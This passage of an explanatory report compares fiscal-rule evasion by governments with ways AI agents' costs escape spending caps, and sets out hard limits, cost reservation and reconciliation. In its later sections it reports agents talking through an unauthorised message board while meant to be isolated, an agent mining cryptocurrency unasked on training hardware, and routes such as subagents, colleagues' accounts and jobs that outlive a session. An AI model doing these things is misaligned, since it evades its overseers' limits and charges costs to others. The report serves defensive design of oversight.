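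Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, added up the deficits of 15 EU countries, in most cases from 1980 to 2003, and compared the totals with actual debt. Past debt and deficits accounted for a debt of 58% of GDP in Greece, which owed 101%, and 49% in Germany, which owed 64%. Across the 15 countries, the yearly increase in debt exceeded the deficit by an average of 1.56% of GDP, about half the deficit that EU rules permit.

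A large gap doesn't prove evasion. Finland had the largest, at 64 points, partly because it used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt. Germany's debt jumped by more than 6% of GDP in 1995, when the federal government took over the debts of the agency that had held East Germany's state companies.

### Hidden deficits under the EU rule

If governments use adjustments to hide deficits, large adjustments should go with low recorded deficits, but only once the deficit limit matters. Von Hagen and Wolff found almost no correlation between the two from 1980 to 1997 (−0.03), but a correlation of −0.53 from 1998 to 2003, when the Stability and Growth Pact was in force.

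A government benefits from hiding a deficit mainly when it would otherwise exceed the 3% limit, so a separate analysis covered cases where a country's debt was set to rise by more than 3% of GDP in a year. In those cases under the pact, each additional point of GDP in adjustments went with a recorded deficit about 0.62 points lower. There was no clear relationship for other governments. The relationship was also much stronger for the part of the deficit caused by the economic cycle, which is the hardest part to cut in a recession.

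The 0.62 estimate leaves out years of surplus, when governments could produce a similar correlation by using the surplus to buy assets, without hiding anything. But the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 1.2, and it rests on only six years under the pact. The study supports the view that governments used the gap under pressure, but it does not show which transactions were evasive.

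### Greece's swaps and statistics

Greece had debts in dollars and yen, and its recorded debt in euros grew as both currencies rose against the euro in 1999 and 2000. In 2000 and 2001, Greece agreed currency swaps with the investment bank Goldman Sachs at an older exchange rate.

Suppose a government owes $10 billion when a dollar costs €1.10, so its debt counts as €11 billion. A currency swap with a bank at an old rate of €1.00 lets it record €10 billion. The bank in effect lends the government the other €1 billion, which the government repays through later payments, but the debt figure leaves this loan out.

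Goldman Sachs says its swaps cut Greece's recorded debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP, and followed the rules of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, at the time. The second claim is plausible because, according to *Eurostat rules described 'Greek-type' swap*, the deal resembled an example in Eurostat's 2002 accounting guide. Eurostat says it first learned of the swaps in early 2010, but the magazine *Risk* had described them in 2003, according to Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps*.

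Wrong statistics distorted Greece's figures more than the swaps did. In 2004 the government revised its 2003 deficit from 1.7% of GDP, well within the 3% limit, to 4.6%, according to Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004). In October 2009 the government revised the 2008 deficit from 5.0% to 7.7%, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%. The recession and election-year overspending explain part of the change in the forecast.

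The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) found that the Greek statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry and that officials sometimes passed on figures by telephone, with no written record. Eurostat had made ten visits since 2004 and publicly questioned the data five times. But it had no power to audit the accounts behind the figures, so it had to rely on figures from the government whose compliance it was checking.

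### Chinese companies and Senegalese loans

A government can also have someone else do the borrowing. For two decades from the mid-1990s, Chinese law largely barred local governments from borrowing in their own name, though they had to pay for most of the country's roads, water systems and housing sites. So they set up companies, known as local government financing vehicles, to borrow from banks and investors. The debt belonged to the companies on paper, but lenders assumed the local government would rescue a company that could not repay.

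China began allowing provinces to issue bonds within official quotas and in 2014 told local governments to stop borrowing through companies, but many continued. In November 2024 the finance minister said local governments had 14.3 trillion yuan of "hidden" debt at the end of 2023, and the legislature approved 6 trillion yuan of additional official bonds to replace part of it. IMF estimates of the companies' total debt are several times the minister's figure, though counting all of it as government debt would exaggerate the problem because the companies also own businesses that earn money. Still, banning local governments from borrowing without removing their spending duties gave them a strong reason to move the debt to these companies.

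Investors in China knew that the companies existed, but in Senegal, a new government announced in 2024 that its predecessor had concealed borrowing. The country's Court of Auditors reported in February 2025 that debt at the end of 2023 was almost 100% of GDP instead of about 74%, and that the 2023 deficit was 12.3% instead of 4.9%. The former president, Macky Sall, has denied wrongdoing. Some of the borrowing was bank loans that had never gone through the normal budget process. A limit can't count a loan that is missing from the government's books, but auditors can look for such loans by comparing those books with the lender's.

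### German special funds

Germany discloses the borrowing that its limit does not count, and the dispute is over what that borrowing pays for. During the pandemic, parliament used the emergency clause in the debt brake, the country's constitutional limit on borrowing, and authorised €60 billion more than the government needed in 2021. In early 2022, parliament retroactively changed the 2021 budget and moved the unused €60 billion to a climate fund. The government counted the borrowing in 2021, when the emergency clause applied, but planned to spend the money in later years. The transfer equalled more than four years of the normal allowance, which was 0.35% of GDP, or about €14 billion a year.

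A group of 197 opposition members of parliament challenged the change. In November 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the act void, which left the government's climate budget €60 billion short. The court held that the government may generally use emergency borrowing only in the year for which parliament approved it (*Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023). It also held that parliament must pass any supplementary budget before the year ends (*Judgment of 15 November 2023*, 2023).

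In 2025 parliament amended the constitution instead. Defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts toward the debt brake, and neither does a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. The fund is meant to pay for additional investment, so economists at the ifo institute have tried to measure how much of the new debt did so:

diverted share = 1 − (additional investment / new debt).

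Suppose the fund borrows €20 billion and spends all of it on railways, while the ordinary budget invests €12 billion less than before. Total investment rises by only €8 billion. The fund has followed its rules, but 60% of the new debt has in effect paid for something other than additional investment.

*Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes* (Höslinger and Lay, 2026) estimates that nearly two-thirds of the federal share of the fund's debt has brought no additional investment, or three-quarters by another method. Its main benchmark is the government's average investment from 2015 to 2024, which was 9.7% of the ordinary budget. In the first half of 2026, €10.1 billion of €21.6 billion in new debt became additional investment and the other 53% was diverted, according to Haberler's *Ifo, Almanya'da yeni borçların yüzde 53'ünün amacı dışında kullanıldığını açıkladı* (2026).

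The finance ministry replies that investment money is spent slowly, which makes early results look bad. Building projects do take time, and dpa-AFX's *Zehn Prozent des Sondertopfs für Infrastruktur aufgebraucht* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the fund had been paid out by the end of July. But Höslinger and Lay allowed for the usual delays within a year, and the diverted share was still above half. Investment from the ordinary budget was €5.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the €8.7 billion that past patterns implied. Bad weather may explain some of this gap, in which case investment should catch up later. But the government plans for ordinary investment to fall between 2027 and 2030, even before adjusting for inflation, which suggests that it won't catch up.

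The main weakness of these estimates is their benchmark. If the government would have cut investment without the fund, the fund prevented a cut that is not included in the estimates.

The fund's safeguards have also proved easy to meet on paper. One requires the government to devote at least 10% of its ordinary budget to investment. In July 2026 ifo found that the government had moved €4.2 billion for roads and railways from the fund into defence spending, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Germania*. The money was still exempt from the debt brake but now counted as ordinary investment, which rose from 9.9% to 10.8% of the budget. ifo also estimates that 38.5% of the extra debt under the defence exemption went to other purposes, as Haberler's *Almanya savunma için aldığı ek borcun üçte birinden fazlasını amacı dışında kullandı* (2026) reports.

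### The case for leaving investment out

It makes sense to treat investment differently because a bridge may last 50 years, but under a yearly limit its full cost counts in the few years of construction. A minister who has to cut spending quickly will find it easier to postpone the bridge than to reduce pensions. Britain's current target therefore lets the government borrow for investment but not for day-to-day spending, as ifa's *How governments have created and cheated on fiscal rules* (2026) describes. But the evidence that fiscal rules depress investment is mixed, according to Acalin and colleagues.

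In one simulation, a government raises investment by 1% of GDP for ten years, borrows to pay for it and does not count it toward the limit. The result depends heavily on how much the government already owes.

| Starting debt | Effect on debt | Additional output for each unit invested |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% of GDP | Rises by 8–10 points, then starts to fall | More than 1 |
| 110% or 140% of GDP | Rises by 15–24 points in a decade and does not stabilise | Less than 0.5 |

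The programme itself costs about 12% of GDP over 15 years. Debt rises by more than that in the highly indebted countries because lenders demand higher interest, which also discourages private investment. These results come from a model and depend on how sharply it assumes interest rates respond to debt.

Acalin and colleagues advise every country against a blanket exclusion for investment, partly because it encourages officials to label ordinary spending as investment. A country with low debt could openly raise its limit by an amount that still lets debt stabilise. A highly indebted country would have to pay for new investment by raising taxes or cutting other spending. A government could also exclude only additional investment and tighten the limit on everything else, but it would still need someone to check that spending was labelled correctly.

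### Public-private partnerships

In a public-private partnership, a company builds something for the government and recovers the cost over many years. Suppose a hospital costs €300 million. If the government builds it directly, the full cost enters the deficit during construction. If a company builds it and the government pays €25 million a year for 25 years, or €625 million in total, nothing enters the deficit until the payments begin.

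That total overstates the difference, because later payments are worth less today. At an interest rate of 4%, the payments are worth about €390 million today, which is €90 million more than the cost of building directly. The extra could be good value if it covers maintenance or if the company bears the risk of delays and overruns. But a minister close to this year's limit has a reason to sign even if the deal is not good value.

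The deal keeps the project's cost out of the deficit only if the government does not bear most of the risk. Otherwise, EU statisticians put the project on the government's books. Von Hagen and Wolff note that a partnership can hide a deficit without producing a stock-flow adjustment. Neither the deficit nor the recorded debt has to rise when the government signs, so an auditor could not detect the commitment by comparing the two and would have to read the contract.

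### Where an agent's costs can escape the count

An agent can incur costs that its limit does not count in similar ways, often without anyone intending it. In each row of the table, the agent's own counter stays within its limit.

| Route | Example | Amount on the agent's counter | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents with separate counters | An agent with a $5 cap starts four subagents, each with its own $5 | Up to $5 | Up to $25 |
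| Another person's account | The agent runs $40 of searches on a colleague's subscription | $0 | $40 |
| Tool providers and third parties | The agent sends 500 inquiries that each take someone three minutes to answer | A few dollars for tokens | 25 hours of other people's work |
| A scheduled job that outlives the session | A check runs every hour for 30 days at $0.40 a time | Almost $0 | $288 |
| A standing commitment | The agent signs a one-year contract at $50 a month | $50 | $600 |

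Subagents resemble the Chinese companies, since the parent directs the work but the spending is charged to another account. Standing commitments resemble partnerships, because most of the spending comes after the period in which the agent made the decision. Scheduled jobs are harder to compare with government spending. They can keep spending after the agent that created them has stopped, so a hard limit on that agent's session can't stop them.

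The 25 hours of work fall on outsiders and never appear on the operator's bill, so a spending cap can't limit them, however carefully the operator adds up its spending. To limit this kind of work, the operator needs a separate cap on the number of messages or requests.

How often agents use any of these routes is unknown, but two incidents show that counts of agents or tokens can miss important activity. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board during a security test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

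The finding matters for limits set separately for each agent, although the investigation did not concern budgets. Suppose an operator lets each of 1,200 agents send 20 requests to an outside website, assuming that no single agent can burden it much. If the agents coordinate on the same site, they can send it 24,000 requests without breaking any limit. Communication also weakens the case for a small reserve in a shared pool. The earlier calculation, in which 100 tasks needed a pool of 240 million tokens, assumed that high use on one task was unrelated to high use on another, but agents that exchange ideas may all pursue the same token-intensive one.

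The other incident concerns computing hardware. Researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported around the turn of 2026 that an agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the hardware they were using to train it, though nobody had asked it to. The team learned of the mining from security alerts, not from the measurements it used to follow the training. A cap on tokens or steps would have been a poor safeguard, because mining uses processor time and electricity but very few tokens or steps.

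### One counter for everything an agent starts

The simplest way to count subagents' spending is to have them share the parent's counter. LiteLLM does this when every model call carries the same session label, and an operator can make it reject calls that have no label. A subagent with a new label would still get a new budget, so the operator's software, not the agent, should attach the label.

Any job the agent schedules should also carry the label. If the project has $30 left, a job that costs $9.60 a day can run for three days before the shared counter stops it. The counter has to stay active as long as anything the agent started is still running. It also has to include tool fees and outside purchases, which LiteLLM's session budget leaves out.

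It is better to prevent an agent from spending through other people's accounts than to count that spending. An agent that has only its own login and payment card can't easily charge spending to a colleague's account. If it has to use a shared account, the account's owner should agree to an amount in advance, and the operator should deduct that amount from the agent's budget.

### Charging commitments when the agent makes them

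Charging the full amount against the limit on the day the agent signs makes sense for every commitment, not only for those made under an exception. The full amount is the most the operator would still have to pay after trying to cancel. For the one-year contract in the table, that is $600 only if the operator has no right to cancel. With one month's notice, it might be $100, and each renewal would be a new decision. For a scheduled job, the charge is the cost per run multiplied by the number of runs. A job with no end date has no finite total, so the agent should have to set an end date.

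This creates the same difficulty that governments have with bridges. With a limit of $100 a day, an agent could never sign the $600 contract, even if paying by the month would cost $900. The operator could exempt approved long-term purchases from the daily limit but still count them in full toward the aggregate cap. If the cap is $2,000, the contract leaves $1,400 for everything else. Exempting these purchases from both limits would leave total spending without a limit.

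A separate allowance for long-term purchases can also pay for ordinary ones, as the German fund seems to have done. Suppose a team spends $300 a month on testing, and the operator adds a $200 testing allowance. If total spending on tests rises only to $350, $150 of the allowance has replaced spending from the ordinary budget. The diverted share is 75%, even if the team has a testing receipt for every dollar of the allowance. The operator could cut the ordinary budget by $150 or merge it with the allowance.

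### Comparing the count with outside bills

No counter will include everything, so the operator should regularly compare its total with what outsiders charge:

unexplained cost = outside bills + unbilled commitments − total on the counter.

Suppose the counter shows $4,200 for the month. The model provider bills $4,000, the cloud provider $900 and the payment card company $600, and the agents have committed to another $300 that nobody has billed yet. The unexplained cost is $1,600. Some of it may be due to timing, for example if the cloud bill includes work from the previous month. Timing differences should reverse, as most harmless stock-flow adjustments do. If the unexplained cost is $1,600 again in each of the next two months, the counter is missing some of the spending.

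The bills should come directly from the providers, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's omissions. Eurostat had a similar problem when it received figures from the government it was supposed to check. The person who reconciles the accounts also shouldn't be the one who has to stay under the cap.

Bills often arrive weeks after the spending, too late to stop it, and the operator never sees charges to a colleague's private account. Records of which outside services the agents contacted can help with both problems. If an agent made 3,000 requests to a paid service and the operator's bills don't include them, the requests were either free or charged to someone else.

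## Measuring use, forecasting need and stopping at the limit

An operator with a complete count of past spending can tell how much of a cap is left, but needs a forecast to judge whether that will be enough to finish the work. Governments and agents both tend to forecast too optimistically, so somebody also has to stop the spending when a forecast turns out wrong.

### Governments that expect their deficits to shrink

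EU governments regularly send the European Commission budget forecasts for at least the next three years. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared official forecasts with actual budgets in 17 European countries, in most cases from about 1999 to 2011. On average, the budget balance turned out worse than forecast by 0.5% of GDP after one year, 1.3% after two and 2.4% after three. With the average three-year error, a government that forecast a deficit of 2% of GDP would have ended up with a deficit of 4.4%.

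Governments were especially optimistic about how fast their deficits would shrink. For every extra point of GDP in the current deficit, they forecast an improvement of 0.47 points within a year, but the actual improvement was 0.17 points. They also seemed to assume that booms would last. For each point that output was above trend, their three-year forecasts were about 1.9 points of GDP more optimistic.

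The 3% deficit limit may have made the forecasts worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, only one forecast by a euro-area government showed a deficit above 3% two years ahead, although euro countries actually exceeded 3% more often than countries outside the euro. Frankel and Schreger estimate that being above the limit made one-year forecasts more optimistic in euro countries than it did in other countries, by about 1.8 points of GDP. For two-year forecasts, the difference was about 2.2 points. A government over the limit could put off the cuts by promising to comply soon.

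The evidence that euro governments with large deficits were unusually optimistic is stronger than the evidence that crossing the 3% limit caused this optimism. Governments with large deficits are more optimistic in general, and when Frankel and Schreger controlled for the size of a euro country's deficit, the effect of being above 3% was no longer statistically significant.

### What independent forecasters change

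A fiscal council can publish its own forecast or criticise the government's. Among euro countries above the 3% limit, government forecasts were about 2.7 points of GDP less biased where an independent body published budget forecasts. No EU government was legally bound to use those forecasts, whereas Chile required its government to use an expert panel's forecasts.

This is only a correlation, as Frankel and Schreger acknowledge. A government that values honest forecasts is also more likely to set up an independent forecaster. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, offered similar evidence and called it tentative. Acalin and colleagues compared forecasts with results in 140 countries from 2000 to 2023 and again found a correlation. In countries with stronger rules or councils, deficits excluding interest overshot forecasts by 0.2 to 0.4 points of GDP less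 than in countries with weaker ones. They also found that many councils, especially in poorer countries, don't publish reports regularly.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) provides better evidence that councils themselves improve forecasts. It compares 55 European and Latin American countries that introduced councils at different times, or not at all, between 1998 and 2019. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council's start, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five years. The delay fits the idea that governments forecast more carefully once they expect a council to keep checking. Many euro countries set up councils because EU law required it after the debt crisis, which weakens the objection that only honest governments have them. But the same reforms tightened other budget rules, which could also have improved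 the forecasts.

### How agents forecast what they will need

Lin and colleagues had five models forecast their own use: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. All are older than today's leading models.

The models worked in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Search-R1 consists of questions that take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench consists of real software problems. The fourth environment is the warehouse simulation described earlier, which covers 24 weeks. Each model did 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

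Lin and colleagues first ran the agents on the tasks without enforcing a budget and logged what they used at every step. They then replayed each log up to a given step, added a summary of use so far, and prompted the same model to estimate how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or report that it could no longer finish within the budget. An estimate of 600 to 900 tokens was too optimistic if the rest of the run used 1,100. Using replays kept the tokens used for forecasting out of the task's total.

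In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Even the best forecaster, Gemini in the warehouse, gave ranges that contained the true figure only half the time. Skill at the task didn't guarantee good forecasts. Opus answered the most search questions correctly (76%), but its ranges contained the true figure 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet.

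The models were also slow to forecast failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still forecast success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the shift towards forecasting failure came in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Nothing in this test rewarded an agent for optimism, so the cause probably differs from the one Frankel and Schreger suspect in governments. But an operator could create such a reward by training agents in a setting where those that forecast success get larger budgets.

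Operators can also get a second opinion from simple arithmetic:

remaining cost = (spent so far / steps so far) × total steps − spent so far.

A simple formula assumes that an agent will keep spending at the same average rate per step, so one that has spent $200 in four of twelve steps would need another $400. In the warehouse, the agents' own forecasts of storage space were usually more accurate than the formula, especially early on, but for money the formula was often about as accurate. It works only when the number of steps is known and the cost per step is fairly steady. It would underestimate the needs of a coding agent whose steps become more expensive as its history grows.

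Training can help with the simpler question of whether the agent will finish. On Sokoban, a small model's accuracy on this question rose from about 26% to 90% after training on worked examples. The ranges it predicted for its resource use improved less, and contained the actual amount 47% of the time after further training by trial and error. When Lin and colleagues skipped the worked examples, the trial-and-error training failed, in some cases because the model predicted that every task was impossible. Skills learned on one task also carried over poorly to others.

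### Stopping a run that looks hopeless

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended when the model first declared the task impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms, as a share of forecasts made during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
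| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because false alarms would have ended some runs that were going to succeed. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks fail at $10 each, and stopping early saves half of that $400. If it also ends three runs that would have succeeded, the $200 saved exceeds the loss only when a finished task is worth less than about $67.

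These savings come from replayed logs, so a live agent might do worse. It would have to use tokens on each forecast, and being asked to forecast might change how it works. On the search questions, the savings were close to zero because the runs were too short for a warning to help.

Long tasks carry the opposite risk, since each forecast adds another chance of a false alarm. If every forecast had an independent 3% chance of being a false alarm, a run with 20 forecasts that would otherwise have succeeded would have a 46% chance of being ended too early. These models are so optimistic that a forecast of failure deserves attention, so for valuable tasks an operator could have a person review the run instead of ending it automatically.

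### When governments reach the limit

Frankel and Schreger wrote in 2013 that EU sanctions were a threat "in theory" and that the penalty in practice was embarrassment. Spain and Portugal became an example in July 2016, when the EU's finance ministers found that neither had done enough to correct a deficit above 3% of GDP. The rules allowed a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. It would have been the first such fine, but neither country was fined.

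The EU had tried to make such fines almost automatic. Under a 2011 rule, a fine proposed by the Commission took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. But the voting rule did not stop the Commission from proposing a fine of zero, citing the difficult economy and the two countries' past reforms and promises to comply. The ministers agreed in August.

Fines would also have increased the deficits they were meant to punish. Portugal's deficit fell below 3% that year and Spain's did in 2018, so cancelling the fines didn't prevent a correction. Both economies were growing, which makes it hard to tell whether the threat of sanctions had any effect.

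The United States tried automatic spending cuts in the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985. The act set deficit targets that fell each year and aimed for a balanced budget in 1991. If officials forecast a deficit well above the target, cuts would follow across a wide range of programmes. The Supreme Court struck down the procedure for ordering the cuts in 1986 because it gave an executive power to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress repaired the procedure in 1987 and moved the target for a balanced budget to 1993.

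The deficit forecast at the start of the year determined whether the cuts took place, and there was no penalty if the actual deficit turned out larger. That rewarded optimistic forecasts and gave Congress little reason to correct an overrun later in the year. In the 1990 budget year the deficit was about $221 billion against a target of $100 billion, partly because of the cost of rescuing failed savings banks. Meeting the next target would have required deep cuts that few in Congress would accept, and in late 1990 Congress replaced the approach with limits on spending and on new tax and benefit laws. The deficit had shrunk relative to GDP in the late 1980s, and the targets may have helped, but the economy was also growing strongly.

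The US debt ceiling is an aggregate cap, and on paper a very hard one, because the Treasury may not borrow above it. But Congress decides on spending and taxes separately, so the country reaches the ceiling when the Treasury has to borrow for commitments Congress has already made. Stopping then would mean missing payments to pensioners, soldiers or lenders. Instead, the Treasury uses accounting measures to gain a few months, and Congress raises or suspends the ceiling, as it has done about 80 times since 1960. In July 2025 Congress raised it by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion.

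The debt ceiling still gives legislators something to bargain with. The 2011 spending caps resulted from a fight over raising it, though that fight also led S&P to downgrade US debt. A limit that applies only after the commitments exist forces a choice between defaulting and raising the limit, and Congress has always raised it.

### Why expected rescue encourages overspending

Socialist economies had a related problem. State-owned companies had budgets, but when one lost money, the state usually covered the loss with subsidies, tax relief or cheap credit. Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai named this the soft budget constraint. A manager who expects a rescue has less reason to control costs and more reason to start projects the company can't afford.

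The harm comes from expecting a rescue, so it occurs even in years without one. The expectation is hard to remove because a rescue can be sensible at the time. Suppose a state company has spent 80 million on a factory that will be worth 50 million when finished, and finishing it will take another 30 million. The 80 million is gone either way, so it makes sense to pay 30 million for a factory worth 50 million. But the whole project costs 110 million, which is 60 million more than the factory is worth. A manager who foresees the second payment can still get the project approved by forecasting a cost of 40 million, which is less than the factory's value.

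Forecast bias and soft limits therefore reinforce each other. A low cost forecast gets a project started, and once some of the money has been spent, it makes sense to continue. The EU has the same difficulty with fines, since punishing a country in trouble may do more harm than forgiving it.

An outside program that counts an agent's tokens doesn't have this problem, because it can refuse the next call however many tokens the agent has already used. The agent can expect a rescue only if the operator, or someone else who can change the cap, tends to raise it.

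### Alerts, hard limits and a $50,000 bill

A soft limit warns someone and lets the spending continue, while a hard limit stops further use. A case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, shows why the difference matters. As Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial company had an agent that looked for errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted blank value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it repeatedly tried to correct the record.

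A company's AI agent, which nobody had attacked, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. They cost about $50,000 (Pogorelec, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, 2026). The agent also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a limit of $10 per call would have stopped none of them. The agent was spending more than $800 a minute, so an alert that took five minutes to reach someone would have arrived after another $4,000 of spending. A hard limit of $1,000 on the whole task would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, in little over a minute. A limit of 20 calls a minute would have slowed the loop enough for a person to step in. Neither limit would have protected the billing databases from a harmful change in one of the first calls, so the agent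 also needed narrower access.

Cloud providers have long offered budget alerts, but limits that stop usage are newer. Google Cloud launched "Spend Caps" for chosen services within a project in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). AWS followed in September with a monthly limit on a whole project, at first for a small number of customers. When usage reaches the limit, the project pauses for the rest of the month.

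Willison, a software developer, argues that hard limits should be the default and that customers who want no limit should have to tick a box accepting the bill. The usual objection is that a hard limit might take a company's website offline on its busiest day, but Willison expects most businesses to prefer that to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. This seems right for small projects. A large retailer could easily lose more than $10,000 in an hour offline, and would do better with a high hard limit and several alerts below it.

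### Reserving the cost before each call

Even a hard limit can let spending exceed the cap if the program adds up costs only after each call. Suppose an agent with a $10 cap has spent $9.95. The program allows another call because the total is still below $10, and if the call costs $0.80 the total becomes $10.75. Twenty such calls starting together would bring it to $25.95. In general,

total ≤ cap + calls running at once × cost of the most expensive call.

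The overrun in Ye and Tan's experiment happened this way.

The remedy is to set money aside before the call starts. The program can't know how long the model's answer will be, but it can set a maximum length. It therefore knows the most the call can cost:

worst case = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price.

It allows the call only if

spent + reserved for running calls + worst case ≤ cap.

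When the call ends, the program records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 8,000 output tokens costs at most $0.42. If the answer uses only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.33 and $0.09 becomes available again. With a $10 cap and nothing yet spent, 23 of these calls can run at once, and the next one has to wait.

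Reservation sometimes blocks a call that would have fit. If the agent has spent $9.60 of its $10 limit, a call that could cost up to $0.42 is blocked, even if it would have cost only $0.33. The program can instead cap the answer at about 6,600 tokens, which lowers the worst case to the remaining $0.40.

Microsoft describes an open-source system, TokenOps, that checks the worst case in this way and either shortens the answer or stops the run. In an early version, a research agent and a second agent that summarised its findings shared a budget of $2. But each agent ran in a separate process with its own counter, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The developers found the mistake and moved the count to a single ledger that both agents use.

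A shared count has to be up to date. If two agents both see $1 left and each reserves $0.80, they can exceed the cap by $0.60. To prevent this, the ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single operation, which adds a short delay to every call. By default, TokenOps avoids the delay by reading a local copy and correcting the shared figure just after the call, but this means parallel agents can briefly overspend.

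Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials and compared the results with runs that had no controls. The average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. The test was small, and Microsoft ran it on its own system. TokenOps also switches to cheaper models and corrects loops, so the savings don't come from the cap alone. It doesn't judge whether answers are right, so a run that finishes within the cap can still give a wrong answer.

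Reservation works only when somebody can name a maximum price. A cloud job that runs until it finishes has no maximum price unless the operator limits its running time. US agencies use a similar method for money that Congress has approved. An official records the commitment when signing a contract, and the law forbids commitments above the approved amount.

### Work that stops halfway

A program that enforces a cap perfectly can still stop an agent at a bad moment. Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new database and the cap stops it after 300. The records are now split between two databases, and starting again might duplicate the first 300. The operator can reduce this risk by having the agent move the records in batches and log each finished batch, so that another run can continue from the last one.

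When work must either finish or not happen at all, the program should reserve the cost of the whole operation before the first step. If moving the records could cost up to $6 and only $4 is left, the agent shouldn't begin. If nobody can estimate the whole cost, the operator can instead reserve enough to undo the work.

At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and prompts it to answer from the information it already has. Microsoft treats a full stop as the last resort, because stopping a sound run itself causes an outage. Once TokenOps has stopped a run, it blocks every later call until a person resumes it. This prevents the agent from restarting its own loop, but a run that stops on Friday night may stay stopped until Monday.

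The early warning works only if the agent has enough budget left to finish. If the warning comes at 80% of a $10 budget, the remaining $2 pays for six calls at $0.33 each, but not for a $3 test run. Operators therefore need to base the warning on the cost of an orderly finish rather than use the same percentage for every task.

The program also needs a rule for calls still running when the agent reaches the cap. Cancelling a model call may save some output tokens, but cancelling a payment or a database change can leave its result unclear. If the program has already reserved the cost of these calls, it can let them finish without exceeding the cap.

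### What stops the operator from raising the cap

The software lets an operator raise an agent's spending cap. Suppose a finished task is worth $500, and an agent has spent its whole $400 cap without finishing but forecasts that another $100 will be enough. Paying $100 for a result worth $500 looks sensible, so the operator raises the cap. If the agent spends that $100 and makes the same forecast again, a second raise looks equally sensible. After four such raises, the operator has spent $800 on a task worth $500 and may still not have a result.

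Each decision relies on the agent's forecast, which Lin and colleagues' results suggest will be too optimistic. The operator could instead look at past runs that reached the same point. If only one in ten finished with another $100, the expected gain from a raise is $50, and the operator should refuse. This rule still allows a raise when a task is close to completion. It needs records of similar runs, including those the operator stopped. New kinds of work lack such records, so the operator could limit the number of raises in advance, as with automatic refills.

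An operator can break such a promise too, so it helps if someone else has to agree. Fiscal councils offer some evidence that an outside body can resist a government. Funcas (2024), a Spanish research foundation, reports that in 2022 the governments of Portugal, Slovakia and the United Kingdom tried to rush budgets through without their councils' scrutiny. The councils refused to go along, and all three backed down. The British government also faced heavy pressure from turmoil in the bond market after a budget without an official forecast.

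These councils defended their legal right to examine the budget, but they had no power to reject the spending. In a company, the finance department could reject an agent's spending if it alone controlled the payment account and the team running the agent could not change the limit. It would need to know the task's expected value and past results to have a sound basis for refusing the team's request.

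Some raises are justified, because the first cap was only a guess. But if an operator raises a $400 cap to $600 on most tasks of one kind, people will plan on $600, and that becomes the real cap. The operator should then refuse further raises unless the records support them.

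## A worked example: setting limits for a purchasing agent

The shop and figures in this example are invented. An AI agent buys the shop's supplies and pays refunds to its customers. The owner is willing to spend $30,000 over 30 days and wants the agent to work mostly without supervision.

### Choosing the limits

The owner holds back $3,000 as a reserve, which leaves $27,000, or $900 a day. Each morning the shop's payment software sets the day's allowance by dividing what remains of the $27,000 by the days left, as in the adaptive split described earlier. The allowance is a soft limit, so exceeding it only alerts the owner. The hard limit is $1,800 in one day. To spend more, the agent has to ask a reviewer, who can pay for exceptions only from the reserve.

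A hard daily limit of twice the average day's spending leaves room for uneven needs and keeps the cost of a one-day fault to 6% of the cap. Keeping the reserve in a separate account also prevents exceptions from enlarging the ordinary budget unnoticed. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes the same separation for large groups of agents, with approved exceptions drawing on their own audited allocation.

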